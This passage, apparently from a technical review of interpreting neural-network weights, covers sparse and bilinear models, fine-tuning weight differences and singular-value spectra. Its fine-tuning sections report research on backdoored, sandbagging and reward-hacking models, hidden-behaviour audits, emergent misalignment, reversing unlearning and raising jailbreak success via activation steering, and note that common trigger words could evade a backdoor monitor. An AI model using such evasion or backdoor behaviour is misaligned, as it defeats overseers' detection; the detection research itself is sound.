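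With 100 attempts per weight, some rules will fit one text by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested each winning rule on a new text, and then on ten more. A weight counts toward the robust rate only if its rule's average score on those ten is high enough and reliably better than that of an uninformative rule.

| Model | Same text | One new text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
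| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All these percentages are shares of the nonzero weights. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 12% to 31%, but this doesn't match any column of the table. Another figure, 20% to 30%, covers only the sparse-model weights whose deletion affects the loss most. The robust rates are the safest summary. By those rates, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in every model have no reliable description, so the claim that most parameters of a sparse model are interpretable depends on counting the zeros.

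The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which were trained on the same stories. The OpenAI model was trained on Python, where short rules about nearby tokens may work better. Part of the gap also arises because hardly any single weight in the dense models had a large effect on the loss, and weights with tiny effects are hard to describe in any model. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

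A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes, and the weight's score depends on the kind of rule allowed. One weight in the quotation circuit scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, because an opening quotation mark can look the same as a closing one. The weight scored 0.83 when rules could also use the previous eight tokens. Some weights that failed the test may need rules about grammar or meaning.

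Descriptions of single weights can reveal more than a description of the neuron they belong to. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Several of its input weights respond to such verbs, but others reduce its activation on "thought" and "believed". A researcher who looked only at texts where the neuron fires might not notice this. A neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers and has nine input weights, with separate ones for numbers of one, two and three digits.

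### MLPs without a nonlinear function

Another way to make weights readable is to change what the neurons compute. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied gated layers without the Swish function, in which a neuron's activation is

$$a = (g \cdot x)(r \cdot x)$$

Such a layer is called bilinear, and its effect on any chosen output direction $u$ depends on a single matrix. If neuron $n$ has the output vector $w_n$, then

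$$\sum_n (u \cdot w_n)(g_n \cdot x)(r_n \cdot x) = x^\top Q\, x, \qquad Q = \sum_n (u \cdot w_n)\, g_n r_n^\top$$

Averaging $Q$ with its transpose doesn't change the result and makes the matrix symmetric. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so the output is a sum of separate terms:

$$x^\top Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

This is exact for every input and requires no text. With Swish, no single $Q$ would work, because the strength of each gate depends on the input.

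Suppose a layer multiplies two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its matrix has the eigenvalues ½ and −½, and the output is

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1-x_2)^2$$

If only one feature is on, with a value of 1, the two terms cancel. If both are on, the output is 1. A pair of eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign can therefore mean that the layer responds only to a combination of features.

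Pearce and colleagues found such a pair in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. They studied a learned feature that promotes words such as "good" after a negation. Two eigenvalues of its matrix stood out, 0.62 and −0.66. The feature needed two inputs, one for negation and another that would otherwise promote words such as "bad", and neither had much effect alone. The two eigenvectors predicted the feature's activation fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66, though Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example for its clarity. In this model and two larger ones, on text where the features were active, approximations from two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the activations of most learned features.

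The method works best on small image classifiers, whose outputs have known meanings. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the strongest eigenvectors looked like pen strokes, and keeping only a few per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Using the weights alone, Pearce and colleagues constructed patterns that made the network misread other digits as a 3. In a deep language model, researchers first need to know which output directions to study. Pearce and colleagues got these from sparse autoencoders, so the results depend partly on the text used to train the autoencoders. Eigenvectors are also perpendicular to one another, while real features may not be.

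Replacing the MLPs leaves attention's softmax in place. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes transformers that also replace the softmax, by multiplying two simpler attention patterns. The weights of such a model define one large polynomial, so researchers can calculate how similarly two models behave without running either on text. Each bilinear layer doubles the polynomial's degree, which reaches 4,096 after twelve layers. The polynomial then has too many terms to write out, so the method works with one layer at a time.

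These changes reduce training efficiency much less than sparse weights do. In tests by Pearce and colleagues, bilinear models reached the same loss as ordinary gated ones when trained for the same time, and a slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. But *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that the models companies deploy still use gated layers with a nonlinear function, so researchers who want a bilinear model have to train one from scratch.

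## Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

Most models in use are fine-tuned versions of an earlier model. When the earlier weights are available, researchers can subtract them and study only what the extra training changed. For each matrix, the weight difference is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$$

Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned weights leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning. This is useful because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and usually changes each one only slightly, so row 12 of a query matrix, for example, plays much the same role in both models. If the two models had been trained separately, there would be no reason for their rows to correspond, and the difference between them would be meaningless.

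If a matrix receives the same input $x$ in both models, its output changes by exactly $\Delta W x$. In later layers, the input usually differs as well. If it changes from $x$ to $x'$, the output changes by

$$\Delta W x' + W_{\text{before}}(x' - x)$$

The second term comes from the old weights processing a changed signal, so the weight difference shows where a change in behaviour begins but not all of its downstream effects.

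### Low-rank adapters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to fine-tune a model, restricts the difference to a few directions. It freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) writes the difference as $\Delta W = s\,BA$, where $s$ is a scaling factor. If $A$ has $r$ rows, the difference has rank at most $r$. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-one adapter has 8,192 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

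Suppose $s = 1$, $A = (0.5,\ 0,\ 1)$ and $B$ is the column $(2, -1)$. Then

$$\Delta W = BA = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2 \\ -0.5 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (2, 5, 1), $Ax$ is 2, so the adapter adds 2 × (2, −1) = (4, −2) to the output. For the input (2, 5, −1), $Ax$ is 0, so the adapter adds nothing. This adapter can only add multiples of (2, −1), whatever the input. Each of ROME's fact edits also adds only multiples of one vector to a layer's output.

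As with a head's query and key matrices, many different pairs of an adapter's matrices $A$ and $B$ give the same product. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by converting each adapter to a standard form based on its singular value decomposition. A transformer trained on the converted adapters could then classify what adapters do and predict how well they perform, without running the language model.

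A rank-one adapter computes a single number at each token, so researchers can study it much as they study a neuron. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) gives hand-picked examples from adapters trained for reasoning: directions that respond to the word "Wait", to single-letter variables in mathematics and to position numbers in the names of molecules. The examples do not show how many of the adapters' directions are readable.

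### Watching the directions that changed

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every direction, but it changes some much more than others. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used the directions that changed most to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. For each layer, they applied singular value decomposition to the change in the attention output matrix and the change in the MLP output matrix, and kept the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix.

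They then ran the model on ordinary conversations and recorded the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. If a later text produces a similarity outside one of these ranges, the monitor flags the text and widens the range to include the new value. The directions come from the weights alone, so finding them requires no example of the trigger.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more text. Among $n$ ordinary texts in random order, the last has a 1 in $n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 texts.

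| What fine-tuning added or removed | Relevant texts flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA (four trigger types) | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor, LoRA (a fifth type) | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor, all weights trained | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor, reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Knowledge of Harry Potter removed | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Hazardous biology and hacking knowledge removed | 36.2% | 0.74% |
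| Harmful answers suppressed | 95.4% | 0.90% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 66.7% to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". These were common in the conversations that set the normal ranges, and detection was much better with other words. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a trigger that ordinary users often type.

Adjusting activations along the same directions can also undo fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan restored 77% of one model's original performance on hazardous biology questions this way, so the earlier "unlearning" had hidden much of that knowledge without erasing it. On a model trained to resist harmful requests, the adjustment combined with a short addition to the prompt raised the success rate of attacks from 9.6% to 82.1%.

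They also used the method to audit three released chat models. They passed a million conversations through each model and had a language model label every direction from the texts that scored highest and lowest on it. The labels for Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned emoji 26 times, compared with once for OLMo and twice for Llama. Qwen did use emoji most often, in 50% of replies to suitable prompts, but the label counts did not reflect the difference between OLMo, which used them in 26% of replies, and Llama, which used them in only 6%. Political content made up 2% to 4% of a sample of OLMo's fine-tuning data but appeared in none of its labels, so the directions do not cover everything in the training data. This kind of audit can reveal a backdoor only if the trigger appears in the conversations.

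Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look for poisoned adapters without running the model. For each of four attention matrices in one layer, they calculate five statistics of the adapter, such as the share of the total strength that belongs to its strongest direction. A simple classifier trained on these 20 numbers separated 50 harmless adapters from 50 poisoned ones without error in each of three model families. The test was easier than this result suggests, because the classifier was trained and tested on the same two kinds of trigger, and no attacker was trying to evade it.

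### Models that describe a weight difference

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what they had learned from fine-tuning, which would give a fuller account than a flag or a label for one direction. They made 4,760 rank-one adapters, each of which caused a model to bring up one topic, such as basketball, but only after a particular three-digit code. They then trained one more adapter on 4,660 of these. When someone attaches it to a fine-tuned model and asks what topic the model was trained on, the model should name the hidden topic.

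On the 100 held-out adapters, Qwen3-4B's answers scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned model directly and 1.38 for guessing from its replies to 20 ordinary questions. The method also worked when the trigger was an invisible character, which had never appeared in training. But it did not recover the code in any of the 100 cases for each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding the behaviour, much as working out a password is harder than seeing what it unlocks.

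The method did not transfer between kinds of change either. A second adapter, trained to summarise news stories that a model had learned, scored 4.22 on that task but 1.22 on hidden topics, about the same as asking the model directly.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and to eight categories of behaviour. They also added a training stage that rewards accurate reports over invented ones. They tested the result on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that had been trained not to confess them. An AI investigator with the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. An attempt counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right.

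False reports remain common. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, 33.0% of the answers mentioned such underperformance, but so did 15.8% of the answers from models that don't do this. In a model that had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 specific habits but never the aim behind them.

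All these adapters learned from behaviours that researchers had planted, but fine-tuning often weakens a model's safeguards by accident. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 213 adapters from a public website, measured how each one affected responses to harmful requests, and trained models to report whether they had become safer, riskier or neither. When both the adapter and the type of harm were new, their best version was right 56.3% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 51.9% for Gemma 3 12B. Always giving the most common answer from training would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%, so the reports are not yet much use for finding accidental damage.

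It is also unclear how much these methods rely on the weights themselves. The adapter runs inside the fine-tuned model, so it may be detecting unusual activations instead. *LoRAcles*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes models that take the adapter's weights as input. According to a model card for one LoRAcle, the weight difference is compressed into a series of direction vectors, and the fine-tuned model never runs. This task is narrower than the one in *Weight Oracles*, which involves simulating a whole network. LoRAcles set a new record on AuditBench and could sometimes describe triggers that depend on a prompt's meaning. But they also report behaviours that the fine-tuned model does not have, and detect only the most prominent changes.

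### A single direction that makes a model misbehave

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues showed that one rank-one adapter is enough to cause it. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. At each token, a rank-one adapter adds a multiple of one fixed vector, so all the misbehaviour must start from that vector. The rest of the model, whose weights are unchanged, produces the harmful answers in response to it.

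The 2025 work also reported that the adapter's vector turned sharply during training, about when the misbehaviour appeared. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn the first time they trained on bad advice. They then trained the same adapter on good advice and on bad advice again. The good advice quickly ended the misbehaviour without another sharp turn, so such a turn isn't a reliable sign that a model's behaviour has changed.

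Rao and colleagues initially found that 40 examples of good advice seemed to correct the model, and that further bad advice did not bring the problem back. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid correction largely disappeared and they could make the model misbehave again.

Soligo and colleagues also looked for a shared direction in the activations of misaligned models. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this depends on the format of the training data:

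| Model | Training data compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice, the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice, unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

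Removing a medical model's own direction made it misbehave less, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model made it misbehave more. A monitor based on one misalignment direction could therefore miss a model that became misaligned in another way, and trying to repair that model by removing the direction could make it misbehave more.

### How many weights fine-tuning changes

Researchers choose how small an adapter is, but when every weight is free to change, the share that does change seems to depend on the type of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, while reinforcement learning usually has it produce its own answers and favours those that score well. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights in ten released models were unchanged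 after reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% were unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning adjusts a small subnetwork. The changed weights were spread across all layers, and the difference matrices had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, whereas a LoRA adapter has low rank. When the researchers repeated the training but updated only these weights, they got almost the same model. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in a run with a different random seed, compared with 37% expected by chance.

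The dispute is about rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in this format are 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.000003 disappears when the weight is rounded. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that most weights in Qwen3-8B are between 0.001 and 0.1 in size, while most single-step updates are between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. Training programs normally keep a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small updates accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that only 0.54% of the weights in the precise copy stayed the same after an update, although nearly all the rounded weights did.

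Mukherjee and colleagues also treated weights that changed by 0.00001 or less as unchanged. This tolerance is stricter for large weights than for small ones, since a weight of 0.0001 could change by 5% and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a tolerance that scales with the weight and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The contrast between the two types of training is therefore real, even if the original figures were somewhat high.

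Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to training on text the model is likely to write itself. They found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own best answers left about 90% of weights unchanged, while a preference-training method applied to unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) emphasises the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Reinforcement learning becomes unstable with large steps, so developers use small ones, and rounding hides most of the resulting weight changes. The two explanations are compatible, because familiar text also produces smaller updates.

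But a weight that looks unchanged after rounding may still have moved throughout training. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes the result of one reinforcement learning run as "a diffuse field of tiny shifts, not a discrete subnetwork". No weight in that run moved by more than 1% of the typical spread of the original weights. The retraining experiment is also consistent with this description, because freezing weights whose movements would have been rounded away should give nearly the same stored model. The list of changed weights is therefore weak evidence about which parts of a model are responsible for a new behaviour.

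### Adding and subtracting differences

Researchers can also use weight differences without interpreting them. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the idea of treating the difference across the whole model as a task vector, $\tau = \theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}$, where $\theta$ is the list of all the weights. Adding several such vectors to the original model should give it several skills, and subtracting one should weaken a skill:

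$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{before}} + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t$$

The numbers $\alpha_t$ set how much of each vector to add. If fine-tuning changes two weights from (1.0, 0.5) to (1.2, 0.4), the task vector is (0.2, −0.1), and subtracting it from the original weights gives (0.8, 0.6).

Subtraction, like deletion, needs a test of specificity. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) follows the common rule of reducing accuracy on the target task as far as possible while keeping at least 95% of performance on a control task.

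Adding task vectors is not guaranteed to work. If fine-tuning on one task raises a weight by 0.3 and fine-tuning on another lowers it by 0.2, the sum raises it by 0.1, which may suit neither task. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), a study of models that match images with text, calls the necessary condition weight disentanglement, meaning that each vector affects the model only on its own task's inputs. Fine-tuning a linear approximation of the model strengthened this property and improved the results of adding vectors. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) notes that combined models still perform worse than models fine-tuned separately for each task.

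In 2025, researchers also took the difference in weights between a chat model and its base model and added it to another base model with the same architecture. This gave the second model similar chat behaviour without further training. By 2026, the method was also in use outside language. For example, *Bus-Conditioned Zero-Shot Trajectory Generation via Task Arithmetic* (2026) applies it to trajectory generation. A successful addition shows that the weight difference is enough to produce a behaviour in a suitable model, but not which of the millions of values in that difference matter or how they work.

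### Behaviour that was already there

All these methods need the weights from before fine-tuning, and developers don't always release those weights. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their monitor to the final weights alone. It detected every use of the backdoor in some models and did little better than chance in others.

Even when both sets of weights are available, subtracting one from the other cancels whatever the earlier model already did. If a developer fine-tunes a model that already has a backdoor, and the new training leaves the backdoor alone, the difference won't show it. Methods that run the whole model are less restricted. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter revealed a hidden behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers when they planted the behaviour after training the adapter, and in 8% to 10% when it was in the original model from the start.

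Fine-tuning can also make an ability the original model already had more likely to appear, in which case the weight difference explains only part of the behaviour. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to predict which prompts would draw harmful answers from the fine-tuned model. The further a prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activation space, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73. The same weight difference can therefore have a large effect on one prompt and almost none on another, depending on how the original model represents the prompt.

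## What the singular values of whole matrices show

Researchers can see what fine-tuning changed by subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones. They usually can't do this for a model's original training, because developers rarely publish the random numbers it starts from. But the singular values of large random matrices follow a known pattern, so researchers can compare a trained matrix with a typical random one. This research mostly considers how large the singular values are, unlike the studies that interpret the singular directions of one head.

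### The random-matrix baseline

Take a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is the smaller number, and fill it with independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. If the matrix is large, nearly all its singular values lie between two limits:

$$s(\sqrt{n}-\sqrt{m}) \quad \text{and} \quad s(\sqrt{n}+\sqrt{m})$$

Between these limits, the singular values of a random matrix follow a curve called the Marchenko-Pastur distribution. For a 768-by-3,072 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, the limits are 0.55 and 1.66. If a trained matrix of this kind has a singular value far outside them, such as 5 or 0.1, training almost certainly produced it. In a square matrix the lower limit is 0, so no value can be unusually small.

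Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with this baseline. In all three models, the query matrices had many values above the upper limit, while the attention output matrices stayed close to the random pattern. To check that the unusual values reflect learning, they ran the models on text and calculated the separate directions along which each matrix's inputs vary. Singular directions with values outside the limits often matched one of these input directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.5 in one of BERT's 768-dimensional layers, while those with values inside the limits matched much less.

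Training can rotate a matrix's directions without changing its singular values, so a matrix that fits the baseline may no longer be random. When Staats and colleagues deleted the largest tenth of the singular values from Pythia's attention output matrices, the model's predictions still became considerably worse.

### An exponent for model quality

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that the shape of the distribution also reveals how well training went. They square the singular values, giving $\lambda = \sigma^2$, and fit a power law to the density of the large ones:

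$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$$

Values near 20 are a quarter as common as values near 10 if $\alpha$ is 2, and a sixteenth as common if $\alpha$ is 4. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail, with more very large values. According to the theory, smaller exponents are associated with better models because a heavy tail is a sign that the weights have captured correlations at many scales. Well-trained matrices should have exponents between about 2 and 4, while exponents far above 6 suggest too little training for the matrix's size.

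Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tested this on hundreds of published networks, using accuracies that others had reported. Their main measure averages the exponent over a network's $L$ matrices, weighting each by the logarithm of its largest $\lambda$:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} \alpha_l \log \lambda_{\max,l}$$

The table gives results for four series of image classifiers. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in test error that a straight line accounts for.

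| Series | Models | $R^2$, weighted exponent | $R^2$, largest $\lambda$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These are strong correlations for a method that uses no test data. But in two of the four series, the largest $\lambda$ did slightly better without the exponent. Networks in the same series also differ mainly in depth, so any quantity that changes steadily with depth would correlate well. Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

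The results for language models were less consistent. GPT and GPT-2 small have the same architecture, but OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on more and better data. Yet GPT-2 small had a higher weighted exponent than GPT (9.62 compared with 7.01), which should indicate a worse model. Martin and colleagues traced this to unusually small values of $\lambda_{\max}$ in many of GPT's matrices. The unweighted exponents correctly indicated that GPT was the worse model, since many of its exponents were very large. But someone who didn't already know which model was better would have had no obvious reason to trust one measure over the other.

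### Is it really a power law?

If the tail follows a power law, the fitted exponent should hardly depend on the chosen starting point of the tail. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, applied this test and found no power law in most of the distributions they studied. They concluded that the exponent is a heuristic for comparing distributions rather than a property of the tail. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) compares several curves for the query, key and value matrices of transformers. It keeps the power law as a reasonable choice, but notes that no statistical test can reliably distinguish it from a log-normal curve without an exceptionally large dataset. The exponent can still be useful if the tail does not follow a power law, but the physical theory behind it then loses much of its support.

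*Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) raises another problem, Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across a whole collection differs from the trends within its subgroups. For instance, networks with smaller exponents might tend to be more accurate among networks of the same depth, but less accurate when all depths are pooled.

Mahoney is also an author of the most recent attempt to explain the correlation. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, acknowledge that the earlier measures lacked a rigorous statistical justification. Starting from a simplified model of training, they derive a score that needs only the final layer's weights. With the best choice of its one adjustable constant, and leaving out a fixed term, the score is

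$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the }\lambda\text{s}}{\text{geometric mean of the }\lambda\text{s}}$$

A lower score is better. If a matrix has two values of $\lambda$, 4 and 1, their arithmetic mean is 2.5, their geometric mean is 2, and the score is 0.11. If the two values are equal, the score is 0. In Wilson and colleagues' theory, there is a best level of heaviness and a model's tails can exceed it, so the rule that heavier tails are better needs qualifying.

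Across six Pythia models, the score had a rank correlation of −0.66 with accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage. Across six Qwen3.5 models, with 2 to 397 billion parameters, its correlation with accuracy on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning was −0.77. Six models are too few to establish much, since random rankings would give a correlation of −0.66 or lower about 9% of the time and −0.77 or lower about 5%. Larger models in a family are usually better, so the number of parameters would probably rank them at least as well as the score does.

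The correlations were much higher, 0.97 to 0.99, when Wilson and colleagues followed the test error of two Pythia models through training. But they set the adjustable constant using the checkpoint with the lowest test error, so this result did depend on test data. The score did not correlate with accuracy for vision transformers, or for image models that randomly switch off inputs to the final layer during training.

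Other researchers use the exponent to guide training, which only requires the exponent to be useful. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (2026) gives smaller learning rates to layers with heavier tails, and *HTMuon* (2026) presents a training algorithm designed around heavy tails.

### Deleting the largest and smallest values

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the directions in the tail, which a correlation with quality does not show. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, they deleted the strongest 1% of singular directions from selected layers of four models with up to 14 billion parameters, choosing the layers from the weights alone. On five reasoning benchmarks, the edited models kept between 42% and 89% of their original scores. The deletion lowered scores more than the average of five comparable edits in random directions in all 20 combinations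 of model and benchmark, and the difference was statistically significant in 18. Shihab and colleagues limit their conclusion to the models, layers and tasks they tested.

The smallest singular values of a matrix can matter more than some of the middle ones. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix into ten equal groups by size and deleted one group at a time. Deleting the largest values always did serious damage, but in the MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting some of the middle tenths. These matrices aren't square, and some of their values lay below the random baseline's lower limit.

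A direction with a small singular value can still contribute a lot to the output if the input has a large component along it. For example, if the singular value is 0.2 and the input's component is 50, the direction contributes 10. A direction with a singular value of 1 and an input component of 2 contributes only 2. In several of the MLP matrices, the directions with the smallest singular values matched directions along which the inputs vary. In Pythia, this match developed late in training.

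Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest singular values before fine-tuning barely affected the final accuracy, while deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that, after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth of the values can be the third most influential tenth. Staats and colleagues infer that fine-tuning relies on the directions associated with the smallest values. But the comparison doesn't establish that fine-tuning stored anything there, because a model can use fine-tuning to repair the damage only if the values are deleted beforehand.

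### When deleting small components helps

An earlier result seems to suggest the opposite. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), which keeps only the largest singular values of a chosen matrix. For each model and task, they tried many combinations of matrix, layer and amount of reduction, chose the one that performed best on a fifth of the data, and tested it on the rest.

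| Task | GPT-J | GPT-J with LASER | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B with LASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from Wikipedia (CounterFact) | 13.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| Facts from Wikidata | 51.8% | 65.9% | 59.5% | 62.0% |
| Multi-step questions (HotPotQA) | 19.6% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| Gender from a short biography | 70.9% | 97.5% | 75.5% | 88.4% |

The improvements came mostly from MLP matrices in later layers, while the same edit in early layers made the model worse. On CounterFact, the questions GPT-J newly answered correctly were mostly about facts that appear rarely in its training data. Before the edit, it often answered these questions with a common word such as "the". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small components of the matrix instead, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right kind, such as the wrong language for someone's mother tongue. They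 suggest that the small components interfere with a correct answer that the large ones already support.

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) offers a related explanation. The MLP matrices partly encode associations between words that commonly follow one another, such as "the" after "in". These associations are useful on ordinary text but interfere when the question calls for a specific name.

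The two findings are compatible. Sharma and colleagues measured accuracy on particular tasks after searching for a matrix whose reduction helped. Staats and colleagues measured how well Pythia predicted ordinary text after deleting values from every matrix of one type. In a similar measurement, Sharma and colleagues also found that predictions got slightly worse, with LASER raising GPT-J's perplexity on its training data from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0. On the gender task, GPT-J's loss also rose even though its accuracy improved. Small components can therefore help a model predict text in general and still push it towards the wrong answer to some questions.

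Staats and colleagues explain the disagreement differently. They argue that small values matter mainly after fine-tuning, and Sharma and colleagues did no fine-tuning. That may be part of the reason, but small values also mattered in Pythia without fine-tuning.

### How much of a head's rank real inputs use

The QK matrix of a 64-dimensional head has up to 64 pairs of singular directions. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, investigated how many of these pairs matter on real inputs. They give each pair the score

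$$I_i = \sigma_i\sqrt{v_i^{\text{query}}\, v_i^{\text{key}}}$$

where the two $v$s measure how much tokens vary along the query direction and the key direction. If every token has the same component along the key direction, the pair cannot affect which tokens the head attends to, so it scores zero, however large its singular value.

Sanyal and colleagues then kept the highest-scoring pairs until they made up a fixed share of the total. In the last four of RoBERTa-base's twelve layers, keeping 70% of the total left an average of 29 of the 64 pairs per head, and the model's score for finding answers in a text fell only from 83.01 to 82.85 out of 100. Applying the same rule to the middle four layers reduced the score to 52.23. Including the data also improved the ranking. On a second set of questions, ranking the middle layers' pairs by singular value alone gave a score of 20.73, while the combined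 ranking gave 59.77 with about ten fewer pairs per head.

Llama-2-7B was the only text generator among the seven models. Discarding 10% of the total in layers 8 to 11 raised its perplexity from 5.47 to 5.58, and doing the same in layers 4 to 7 raised it to 8.11. The edit to layers 8 to 11 still lowered its score on a test of truthful answers from 0.536 to 0.495. The decomposition is only approximate for Llama because the model uses rotary position embeddings.

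This was safe in late layers of the question-answering models and in earlier layers of Llama and the image classifiers. Sanyal and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, but they mostly tested different tasks on different models, so the architecture could also be responsible. A low used rank is also not a reliable sign that a layer can be reduced safely. In the image model ViT-B, the method removed more rank from the first three layers than from the three it recommended, yet accuracy was slightly lower when the first three were reduced.

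### Different behaviour from the same singular values

Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs, but don't identify the directions it stretches. A matrix that triples the "cat" direction and leaves "dog" unchanged has the same singular values, 3 and 1, as a matrix that does the reverse, so no statistic based on those values can distinguish them. Likewise, a matrix that helps a model answer honestly has the same singular values as a rotated version that does something else. Singular values can help researchers rank similar models, find matrices that training changed a great deal, or decide what to compress. To connect them to a particular behaviour, researchers have to interpret the directions, or edit the matrix and test the model.

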